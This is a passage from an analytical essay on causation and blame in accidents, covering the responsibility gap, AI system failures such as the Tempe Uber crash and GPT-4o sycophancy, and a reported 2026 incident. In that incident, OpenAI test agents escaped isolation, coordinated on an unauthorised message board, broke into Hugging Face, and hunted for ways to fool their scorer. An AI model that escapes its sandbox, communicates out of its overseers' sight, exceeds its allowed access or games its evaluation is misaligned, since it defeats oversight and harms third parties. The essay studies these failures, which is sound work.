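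The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite mistake, blaming the nearest human operator for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled. She calls this a *moral crumple zone* because the operator absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. One of her examples is the blame that fell on the operators at Three Mile Island. Porter and colleagues see the same danger for clinicians who approve an AI system's recommendations. They also see it in the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, after which only the safety driver faced criminal liability.

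The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone can occur together. If a company persuades everyone that nobody could have foreseen what its machine did, the person assigned to watch the machine is the easiest one left to blame.

### "The cause is distributed, so nobody is to blame"

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, argue that humans and machines produce actions together, and conclude that responsibility "cannot be attributed to discrete actors". Medsker and Virmani, who want more accountability, write of AI agents that "the failure is everyone's and no one's". People who go further and excuse everybody seem to rely on an argument like this:

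1. Many contributors brought about the outcome, and none could have done it alone.
2. So no single contributor caused the outcome.
3. People deserve blame only for what they caused.
4. So nobody deserves blame.

The first premise is often true, but the second does not follow, because it confuses being *a* cause with being the *whole* cause. If every contribution was necessary, each contributor passes the but-for test. If some were redundant, each can still be an actual cause or part of one. Otherwise, two arsonists who each set a fire large enough to destroy a house could both escape responsibility, since the other's fire would have destroyed it anyway.

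We could weaken the second step to "each contributor caused only a small part". But when causes interact, the outcome cannot be divided into parts unless someone first chooses a baseline. The weaker step also makes blame depend on the number of accomplices, yet a guard who takes a bribe to leave a door unlocked is no less to blame if the burglars bring two more people.

The third premise is too strong as well. A technician who switches off an alarm to get some sleep deserves criticism even if nothing happens that night. We can blame him for violating a duty without tracing any harm to him. For the same reason, Bennett's hesitation about assigning *full* responsibility does not affect most ordinary accusations.

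The conclusion can still be true if everyone met a reasonable standard or nobody could have known the danger. The committees that lengthened the inspection intervals for the MD-83 may be an example, at least for some of the steps. But the reasonable conduct or unavoidable ignorance of the contributors would then excuse them, not their number. Anyone who wants to excuse thirty people on these grounds therefore has to check each person's case.

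Kropp and Renner's example supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. Noah, a boy with compulsive handwashing, may try a wristband that signals when his stress rises. His therapists cannot check how the sensors process data, and they depend on his parents and on technicians. No one can answer for the whole treatment, but the manufacturer can answer for the sensor's accuracy, and the therapists can answer for offering a device that researchers have not fully validated. Kropp and Renner define accountability as attaching to an agent who must answer for consequences. Their advice to look at how the network is coordinated is sensible and compatible with holding individual members to specific duties.

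### A claimed impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga try to turn the responsibility gap into mathematics. They claim to prove that above a certain level of AI autonomy, no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can be legitimate. They set four conditions:

- **Attributability:** only agents who affect an outcome can be responsible for it.
- **Foreseeability:** no agent's share of responsibility can exceed the probability with which it could foresee the outcome.
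- **Non-vacuity:** at least one agent's share must exceed some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 100%.

They measure an AI agent's autonomy, Λ, by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They then consider a loop of n agents, including people and machines, in which each influences the next, and an outcome that only members of the loop affect. If every AI agent in the loop has an autonomy of at least Λ, they argue, no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares therefore add up to at most

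n(1 − Λ),

which is below 100% whenever Λ is above 1 − 1/n. For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. At an autonomy of 0.7, the shares reach at most 3 × 0.3 = 90%, and nobody can take the remaining 10%.

The arithmetic in the last step is correct, but the bound on foresight appears to be wrong. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive it from how much information each agent has about the outcome, but someone with no information can still assign a high probability. Before a fair coin lands, nobody has information about the result, but anyone can give heads a probability of 50%. At full autonomy, their bound would make that probability 0%. If an AI agent can pick any of a hundred plans and all of them would crash the market, its supervisor can foresee the crash without knowing which plan the agent will pick.

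The conditions also conflict in cases without autonomous machines. Suppose a driver glances at his phone, which creates a 1% risk of hitting a parked car, and he hits it. The foreseeability condition limits his share to 1%, while completeness requires 100%. Adding a perfectly obedient AI system with the same foresight raises the total to only 2%. Yet Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that legitimate assignments always exist when there is no loop. The problem seems to be the foreseeability condition. In ordinary morality, foreseeing a small risk can make someone fully answerable for the result, especially if the risk was pointless.

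The model also assigns no responsibility to a developer who built the AI agent or a manager who deployed it unless they are in the loop, because by definition only members of the loop affect the outcome. In a real case, both would usually pass the but-for test. The theorem assumes that the loop settles into a stable equilibrium, which excludes the runaway feedback in many of the worst failures.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they say this checks only whether the model is consistent, not whether it fits real systems. Their invented hospital and trading firm score 0.175 and 0.621, both below the threshold, and the trading firm crosses it once they raise its agents' autonomy. They also concede that the impossibility disappears if a group as a whole can be responsible. Courts already do something similar through joint and several liability, which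 lets a victim recover the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers. The paper therefore gives little reason to think that accountability is impossible. At most, it shows that one way of dividing responsibility into percentages fails, which the careless driver example shows more simply.

### How people judge AI, users and developers

Juries and voters don't use formal definitions, so it is useful to know how they judge such cases. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with participants in Britain and the United States. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also estimated how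 likely the losses would have been without that party.

In the first experiment, with 50 participants, the AI system scored 80 for causation and the user 42. The second varied who chose what:

| Who chose the goal and the method | Causation: AI | Causation: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI the method | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
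| The AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about as likely without the user as without the AI, but they blamed the user almost twice as much as the AI. So they did not base blame only on but-for causation. Giving the AI control over the goal as well as the method made no significant difference to its causal rating, which is surprising because the AI was seeking power in that story.

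The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI system instructed a human. When the instructions included the hacking, participants again held the human more responsible, although he was now following orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse than an AI system. If so, an AI system that gives criminal orders may receive less blame than a person who gives the same ones.

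In the fourth experiment, the story included a developer who had either ignored a failed safety test or not run the test. Participants rated the developer as highly causal in both cases. They rated the user as less causal than in the earlier stories, but their ratings of the AI system barely changed. This is some evidence against the fear that people will blame an AI system and overlook its developer, at least when they are told what the developer did.

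The fifth experiment described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the user a causal rating of 25, compared with 51 in the second experiment, where the user did the same thing but the system was a single unit. The two experiments had different participants, but the gap is large. This result is the most troubling one for anyone who writes accident reports, because a company might reduce the blame on one party just by describing the others in more detail.

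The experiments are limited because all five use the same kind of crime and tell participants exactly what each party did, which the parties to a real case often dispute. They also show how people assign blame rather than how they should. Still, the ratings regularly add up to more than 100, so the participants evidently did not treat causation as a fixed total to divide among the parties.

### The Iberian blackout

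At 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a factual report that October. The report described the event as the first known blackout in Europe involving a cascade of excessively high voltages, and set out the sequence of events without assigning responsibility.

The Spanish grid had too much reactive power, whereas the Ohio grid in 2003 had too little. Excess reactive power raises the voltage, and power plants can counteract this by absorbing some of it. Earlier that day, power had begun to swing back and forth across the European grid, and the operators' measures calmed the swings but also raised the voltage. Generators in southern Spain then disconnected. Some of them had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and protective systems disconnected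 more generators.

The Spanish government had published its own findings in June 2025 and called the causes "multifactorial". It found that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled too few plants that could control voltage, and had not replaced one that became unavailable the evening before. It also found that some plants had absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and some generators had disconnected improperly.

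Each side emphasized the part of the explanation that suited it. Red Eléctrica said its planning had been correct and there would have been no blackout if the conventional plants had controlled the voltage as the rules required. The association of large electricity companies replied that its members had followed the rules and that the operator was responsible for scheduling enough plants. The finding that the blackout had several causes may have been correct, but it was also convenient for the government, which did not have to name one culprit. The state owns a fifth of Red Eléctrica's parent company, and the opposition was blaming the government's energy policy.

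The two companies' counterfactuals could both be true, even though their arguments sound contradictory. Perhaps the grid would have survived if the plants had absorbed more reactive power, and perhaps it would also have survived if Red Eléctrica had scheduled another plant. In that case, both failures pass the but-for test and have a degree of responsibility of 1, and neither company can use the other's failure to reduce its own responsibility.

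The companies' underlying disagreement is about duties. To settle it, one must know how much reactive power the rules required each plant to absorb, how much it did absorb, and what reserve a careful operator would have scheduled for a sunny spring day. Meters recorded the amount absorbed, but the other two depend on how one reads the grid code.

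## Failures of AI systems in use

Nobody uses an AI model (the trained program that turns an input into an output) by itself, though people usually ask what was wrong with the model when a chatbot gives harmful advice or a driverless car hits someone. A company trains the model on data that somebody collected, adds standing instructions (a *system prompt*), runs it on servers that divide up the requests, and tracks a few measures of its performance. Users fit it into their work, and managers decide how much delay to accept for a safety check. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, count all of this as the "AI system", along with the incentives and political forces around it.

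That definition is so broad that it is hard to say what it leaves out, which brings back the stopping problem. It is still a useful corrective, because two of the four failures described below involved no fault in the model.

### Passing the test and doing harm

AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. If a model predicts infections in newborns, its AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen sick infant higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

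Suppose a hospital tests such a model on 1,000 infants, 20 of whom are sick. The model flags 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980, so it classifies 90% of each group correctly. But only 18 of its 116 alarms are for sick infants. After a month, the doctors respond promptly to only half of the alarms. They also check less carefully for infections themselves, because they expect the alarm to catch them. Before the hospital bought the model, the doctors caught 12 of every 20 infections early, and now they catch nine.

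The model's AUC is the same as on the first day because nothing the doctors do affects it, so an auditor who examined only the model would pass it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed, but she was looking at her phone.

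The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. The software's designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When the software finally registered an emergency, it waited a second before acting, because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms.

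Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to stop it and Uber's self-driving system from interfering with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and a root-cause account would also focus on her. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. But Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB described these as a consequence of Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

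The driver and the software were supposed to be independent barriers, but the driver's attention depended on how well the software worked. The better an automated system works, the less its human monitor has to do, and the harder it is to keep watching. Kroll and colleagues cite research from 1983 that had already identified this problem, so Uber had good reason to expect it. They call the driver a moral crumple zone, meaning a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. This is only partly right, because she had little control over the design but could have put down her phone.

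### The chatbot that agreed too much

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

To train such an update, OpenAI rates the model's responses with several *reward signals* and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

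This would be a threshold effect. Suppose the primary signal can withstand 10 units of pressure towards agreeable answers, and each of three changes adds 4 units. Any one or two of the changes would be harmless, but all three add 12 units, which exceeds the limit, so someone who tests them one at a time will approve them all.

However, OpenAI also tested the combined model, so the interaction cannot be the whole explanation. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it.

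That user trial was a weaker safeguard than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up clicks, which the update had just trained the model to get. If flattery gets clicks in training, it will get them in a trial too, so the trial was likely to count flattery as an improvement, just as the training had.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was close to a root-cause account: the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, OpenAI also cited the other changes in the update, the missing test and its decision to overrule the testers. It is still unclear how much the clicks contributed. OpenAI called its analysis an early assessment, and withdrawing the whole update solved the problem without showing which part had caused it. Since the update included three changes, a full answer would require training and comparing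 eight versions of the model, one for each combination of changes.

### Three bugs at once

In August 2025, users of Claude, a family of models made by the company Anthropic, began to complain about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the software that runs the models:

| Fault | Introduced | What happened | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
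| Routing | 5 August | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 4 September |
| Configuration | 25 August | English answers occasionally contained Thai or Chinese characters, and code contained obvious errors | 2 September |
| Compiler | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most likely next word | 4 September |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the servers shared their load, and in the worst hour, two days later, the fault affected 16% of requests. Routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's later requests in that conversation were likely to go there too.

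Sticky routing made the complaints confusing. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 requests in one conversation, and 0.8% of the requests go to the wrong server. If the system chose a server separately for each request, about 330 people would get at least one bad answer. If it never switched servers within a conversation, eight people would get only bad answers and the other 992 would get none. The average quality is the same in both cases.

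The compiler fault reached users after engineers removed a workaround that had been hiding it. A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely next word sometimes disappeared, and they added the workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to two parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision. They fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the root cause. Nobody had known that the workaround was also hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, in a shortcut for finding the most likely words.

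Complaints jumped on 29 August, so someone looking for a single root cause would probably have blamed the load-balancing change made that day. But reversing that change would have left the original routing fault and the other two faults in place.

This failure was less nonlinear than it first appears, because each of the three faults made answers worse by itself and had its own repair. Together they made diagnosis harder, since they produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Anthropic's tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The engineers did find the root causes, though slowly.

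### The same model, a worse product

Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026 with Claude Code, a tool in which its models write and edit software. Willison (2026) stresses that the models were not to blame. The faults were in the "harness", the software between the model and the user. gu-log (2026) quotes the dates from Anthropic's post-mortem of 23 April:

- **4 March to 7 April:** Claude Code used less reasoning by default. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, this was because some users had faced extremely long delays.
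- **26 March to 10 April:** A change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it went on clearing it at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful.
- **16 to 20 April:** A new line in the system prompt asked for shorter answers.

By these dates, the three changes were never all active at once, although The Decoder writes that they "combined" to cause the drop in quality. The first two overlapped for about twelve days, and the third began six days after the second ended. They combined mainly in the experience of users, who saw two months of trouble and reasonably looked for one cause. In an independent audit of 6,852 session files, Stella Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first.

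According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic did not notice sooner because its staff used different versions of the tool from the public, the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the prompt. Small drops are hard to detect anyway because test scores vary by chance. If a model passes 80% of 500 test tasks, its score will often change by two or three percentage points from one run to the next.

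### How systems thinking entered AI safety

Researchers had begun applying the ideas of Perrow and Leveson to AI a few years earlier. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) proposed examining a system's complexity and coupling instead of searching for a root cause. They also described "bursting", a failure that engineers encountered in the 1970s and 1980s in controllers that adjust themselves to the machine they control. During a long calm period, such a controller gets too little varied data to keep its estimates accurate, and they slowly drift until the machine suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillation supplies the missing data, the controller corrects itself, and the oscillation stops. As in Rasmussen's model, the quiet period makes the drift possible, though here no people are involved.

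Dobbe's contribution was to take seven lessons from Leveson's work and apply each to AI:

1. A highly reliable system can be unsafe, and a safe one can be unreliable.
2. Chains of events leave out much of what causes an accident.
3. Probabilities are not always the best way to understand risk.
4. The working environment produces operator errors.
5. Software that does exactly what its specification requires can still be dangerous.
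6. Systems tend to move towards higher risk, and people can detect this.
7. Blame gets in the way of learning.

Dobbe illustrates the third lesson with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly using a risk-classification system. Dobbe argues that the Dutch system could act on families but lacked safeguards, used illegitimate inputs, and had no process model of how a false accusation would affect a household. The diagnosis is fair, but officials could have reached it without control theory by asking what happens to an innocent family.

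In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use systems thinking to argue that some research, such as work on safety culture or cheaper inspections, could reduce existential risks without blocking any particular path to disaster. Existential risks are those that could permanently limit humanity's potential. Critics sometimes ask how a given project would directly prevent such a catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that this demand assumes linear causality, a one-way chain of cause and effect, whereas modern systems also contain feedback loops, multiple causes and emergent properties.

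They are right that indirect causes count, but that has little to do with nonlinearity. An indirect cause can be part of an ordinary causal chain, and Mackie's formula already allows for many causes at once. Their reply removes a bad reason for rejecting a project but does not show that the project helps, since almost any research could be said to have some diffuse benefit to safety culture. A funder who stops asking for a direct link can still ask whether organisations that adopt the work would have fewer failures than those that do not.

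### STPA on machine-learning systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested whether STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards before an accident, works on systems that learn. They chose three:

- A Dutch early-warning system that uses linear regression to predict blood infections in premature infants.
- A Canadian system that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes by *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns from rewards.
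- Online tools that generate images from text, which artists use for storyboards.

Rismani consulted the developers of the two medical systems and studied the image tools through eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people, then carried out the analyses. The basic steps worked, but several needed changes. Traditional STPA mostly concerns deaths, injuries and damage, but the losses here included privacy, comfort and artistic diversity. Developers also knew little about what an image model had learned, so it made more sense to draw the system's boundaries around processes such as data collection than around the model.

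Control roles were not fixed either. The infection warning is advice if a doctor may ignore it, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the warning system in effect controls them. An analyst who diagrams only the first arrangement will miss the hazards of the second. The analysis also found a type of scenario that Rismani and colleagues consider unique to AI, in which retraining or wider use changes a system's capabilities faster than the safeguards change. The car ferry and anti-theft device cases suggest that wider use, at least, was already a problem before AI.

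Rismani and colleagues turned these changes into a guideline called PHASE. They claim that, among other benefits, it lets an analyst trace a harm back to whoever could have prevented it. For example, a misdiagnosis might come from missing data, a badly trained model, a doctor who misread the alarm, or a combination. The study does not show that the guideline finds more real hazards than other methods, since nobody compared the results with a benchmark or with later accidents. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that different analysts may get different results, that control diagrams represent collaboration poorly, and that none of their cases involved AI agents. An earlier study by Rismani and others, which Kroll and colleagues cite, suggests that practitioners also struggle to connect controls on components with the hazards of a whole system.

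### Lessons from past disasters

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI companies are repeating mistakes that safety researchers have documented for decades. They list six:

| Mistake | Past example | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating risk | Challenger | Treating benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Rewarding growth over safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers who cannot veto a release |
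| Permanent rush | Chernobyl | Rapid releases and talk of an "AI race" |
| Suppressing bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Sidelining research on harms |
| Assuming that safe parts make a safe whole | Chernobyl | Relying on filters and prompts |
| Pushing responsibility onto operators | Uber in Tempe | A "human in the loop" who takes the blame |

In the least familiar example, a bank's risk department found in a stress test that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors started the run that destroyed it.

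Kroll and colleagues warn that a company cannot simply install a safety culture. An official critic achieves little without independence and influence over decisions, and documentation can become an empty ritual. Their most concrete model is the software industry's own practice of *site reliability engineering*, which uses "error budgets". A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes a month. Once it has used up those minutes, the team delays new features. They think this works mainly because managers commit themselves in advance, so engineers do not have to win an argument for each delay.

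Their central historical claim is that people knew about the hazards before catastrophes and did not act on them, so the catastrophes were not freak accidents. They do not count the warnings that no catastrophe followed, which leaves the claim open to Perrow's reply about the thousands of reports that reached the nuclear regulator. The claim also fits badly with their remark that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system. Both can be true if the people who knew of the hazard could not change the design, but then part of the problem is finding the right warning in time.

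The recent cases give mixed support to the idea that the hazards behind a failure are known beforehand. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before its update, and researchers had found long before the Tempe crash that people who monitor automation become inattentive. But nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the compiler fault that the workaround was hiding.

Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI", whether these treat AI as a disaster in itself or concern hypothetical future inventions. They object that such questions draw attention away from how components interact in real systems. It is reasonable not to treat AI as a disaster in itself, since a model on a disconnected hard drive harms nobody. But a virus in a freezer harms nobody either, and we can still sensibly ask which viruses are more dangerous. If changing only the model changes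 the harm, then the model is one of the causes of that harm.

Dismissing hypothetical systems is harder to defend, because hazard analysis deals with losses that have not happened yet. Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend exercises in which a team imagines that its project has already failed. Their paper appeared in 2026, and in July of that year OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, which would have sounded hypothetical not long before.

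They favour STAMP but question whether it will carry over to learned systems. Engineers write down what an autopilot should do, whereas a model learns its behaviour from examples, so there may be no specification to check it against. They also worry that describing injustice in terms of losses and control actions will oversimplify it, and that people will assume a system is safe because it passes a STAMP analysis. Rismani and colleagues partly answer the first doubt, since they were able to analyse learned systems, but they drew the system boundary around development and use rather than around the model, and left what happens inside the model largely unexplained.

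### In defence of work on the model

*Alignment* research tries to give models the intended goals, *robustness* research tries to make them withstand attacks and unusual situations, and *interpretability* research tries to explain what happens inside them. Kroll and colleagues accept that good performance on these component-level measures is necessary, but think the field confuses such performance with safety.

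Hendrycks and Mazeika had already offered a way to combine the two approaches. They write

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability,

and match each factor with a kind of research. Alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Work on institutions can reduce all three. They use the multiplication sign only to indicate interaction, but if we take it literally, halving each factor cuts the risk to an eighth. As with the solvent fumes, there is then no fixed share of the risk that belongs to the model and no general answer to which kind of work matters more.

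Another reason to work on the model is that it may be part of thousands of products, so repairing it once helps all of them. Interpretability could also give developers the kind of feedback that Leveson's own approach requires and that developers in the image-model study largely lacked.

Kroll and colleagues would reply that a better component can still make the system worse. More accurate face recognition, for example, makes surveillance more effective. And a test achieves little if managers release a product that fails it. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised both to add a test for sycophancy to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user trials look good. The test gives a worried employee better evidence than a feeling that something is off, but whether it stops a bad update will depend on how OpenAI applies the second promise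 when a launch is already late.

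## Failures among many AI agents

Testing a single model gives a company little idea of what many copies of it will do together. An *AI agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers often combine several agents into a team, where one might look up facts, another do the arithmetic and a third check the answer. Agents can also affect one another without anyone intending it. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

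### Finding the culprit automatically

When a team of agents fails, someone usually has to read a long log to find out where it went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tried to give this job to a language model, and first had to define the culprit. Take a log τ in which agent i makes a mistake at step t, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the team fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistake with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones so that they are correct too, which gives a new log τ′. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

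Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

Zhang and colleagues use a but-for test, under which an error is decisive if the failure would not have happened without it. If a log contains several decisive errors, they blame the earliest.

Researchers collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer practical research questions. Three experts marked the responsible agent and step in each log. This took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. The experts worked from the logs, so even the answers treated as correct are judgements about what a repair would have achieved.

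GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once, and the right step 14.2% of the time when it read one step at a time. Neither method achieved both figures, and reading the whole log identified the right step only about 9% of the time. Random guessing would identify the right agent about 21% of the time and the right step about 12% of the time. In the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), almost none of the predicted steps were right.

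The methods were more useful when their results were taken together across many failures. In a hand-built system with several specialised agents, all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, which may be all a developer needs to decide what to improve first.

Later methods did better on the same failures. In RAFFLES (2025), one model proposes which agent and step caused the failure, and others criticise its reasoning. It got both right in over 43% of the failures from automatically generated systems and over 20% of those from the hand-built system. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has the model imagine a repair and predict the result before naming a step, and reported identifying the correct step in about 47% and 29% of the two sets, respectively. Newer models may well score higher, but some of the difficulty comes from trying to name a single agent and step.

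Suppose three agents work out how many doses of a vaccine a town needs. The researcher misreads the population as 84,000 instead of 48,000. The calculator allows two doses per person and gets 168,000. The checker should look up the population again but approves the answer without doing so. Correcting either the researcher's error or the checker's would have led to the right answer, so both errors are decisive. The rule attributes the failure to the researcher because it acted first. But a developer might sensibly repair the checker instead, because a working checker would also catch other mistakes.

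Suppose that the calculator also multiplied by three instead of two. If we correct only the researcher's mistake, the answer is still wrong, at 144,000. Correcting only the calculator's mistake isn't enough either, so neither mistake is decisive on its own. The instruction to adjust later steps seems to let us correct the calculator as well, which would make the researcher's mistake decisive. But if we correct every later step, the first mistake in a log will usually count as decisive, even if it did no harm. A low score on this test may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what would have happened after a correction.

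Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, asked which kinds of failure occur instead of which agent was to blame. They studied about 150 logs closely and derived 14 kinds of failure in three groups, with these shares in an early version of the paper:

- Problems of specification and design made up about 42%. For example, an agent ignores its instructions, repeats steps or does not know when to stop.
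- Problems between agents made up about 37%. For example, one agent withholds information that another needs.
- Problems of verification made up about 21%. For example, an agent checks the result badly or not at all.

This approach can count both the researcher's misreading and the checker's lapse, because it does not require a single culprit. Annotators also agreed well, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, the shares describe how often each kind of failure appeared, so a developer cannot tell from them how many tasks a better checker would have saved.

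### The break-in at Hugging Face

In these studies, designers gave each agent on a team a role, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had none because OpenAI intended them to work separately. They were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret piece of data, called the *flag*.

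From 7 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of these runs. Agents got past their isolation and reached the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). They investigated for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack,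 over 90% took part.

No agent was clearly the ringleader. While it was active, the leading coordinator in the days before the attack sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were directing most of the attack. It still had real influence, since nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

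The agent that started the board is not a convincing root cause either. Another board, unknown to the founder, had been active for about five hours. Without the founder, the agents might have gathered there. The founder can still be an actual cause, like the fire that reaches the house first, even if something else would have taken its place.

The attack was also largely pointless, because the agents had already found a way to work out the flags and could have got full marks by submitting them. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and they wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would check how they got the flags. OpenAI's version had no such check, so in Leveson's terms the agents had a wrong process model of their own test. They searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool the scorer. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 showed an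 interest in the scorer.

### Five conditions

The two companies' systems had many flaws, but five conditions on OpenAI's side stand out:

- Some tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness, which nobody had planned.
- OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, partly to measure the models' full abilities. Its monitors, which look for dangerous plans in a model's written reasoning, did not cover these runs.
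- Separate runs shared an internal service for installing software, and agents could use it to leave messages for one another.
- OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an unreleased research prototype, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.
- Staff saw several warning signs but did not connect them.

There had been warnings since spring. On 8 May an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that depended on web links it could not open. It tried to get around the restriction, failed, and accidentally left a file on the shared service. Four days later another agent, which also lacked a file, deliberately left a note there asking other agents for it. By late May an internal team had seen an agent use such messages and gain forbidden internet access.

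OpenAI's technical report describes another alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy activity by the agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI then blocked the known route, rebuilt the service and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not know at the time how significant the messages were.

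These conditions were not independent. Willison dates the start of the persistent model's training to 11 June, when the first message board was already available to it. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication had increased over a training run that contributed to this model. The missed May warnings may therefore have helped create the habits that mattered in July. If so, the model's surroundings shaped its behaviour, which then changed those surroundings.

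### Which conditions pass the but-for test?

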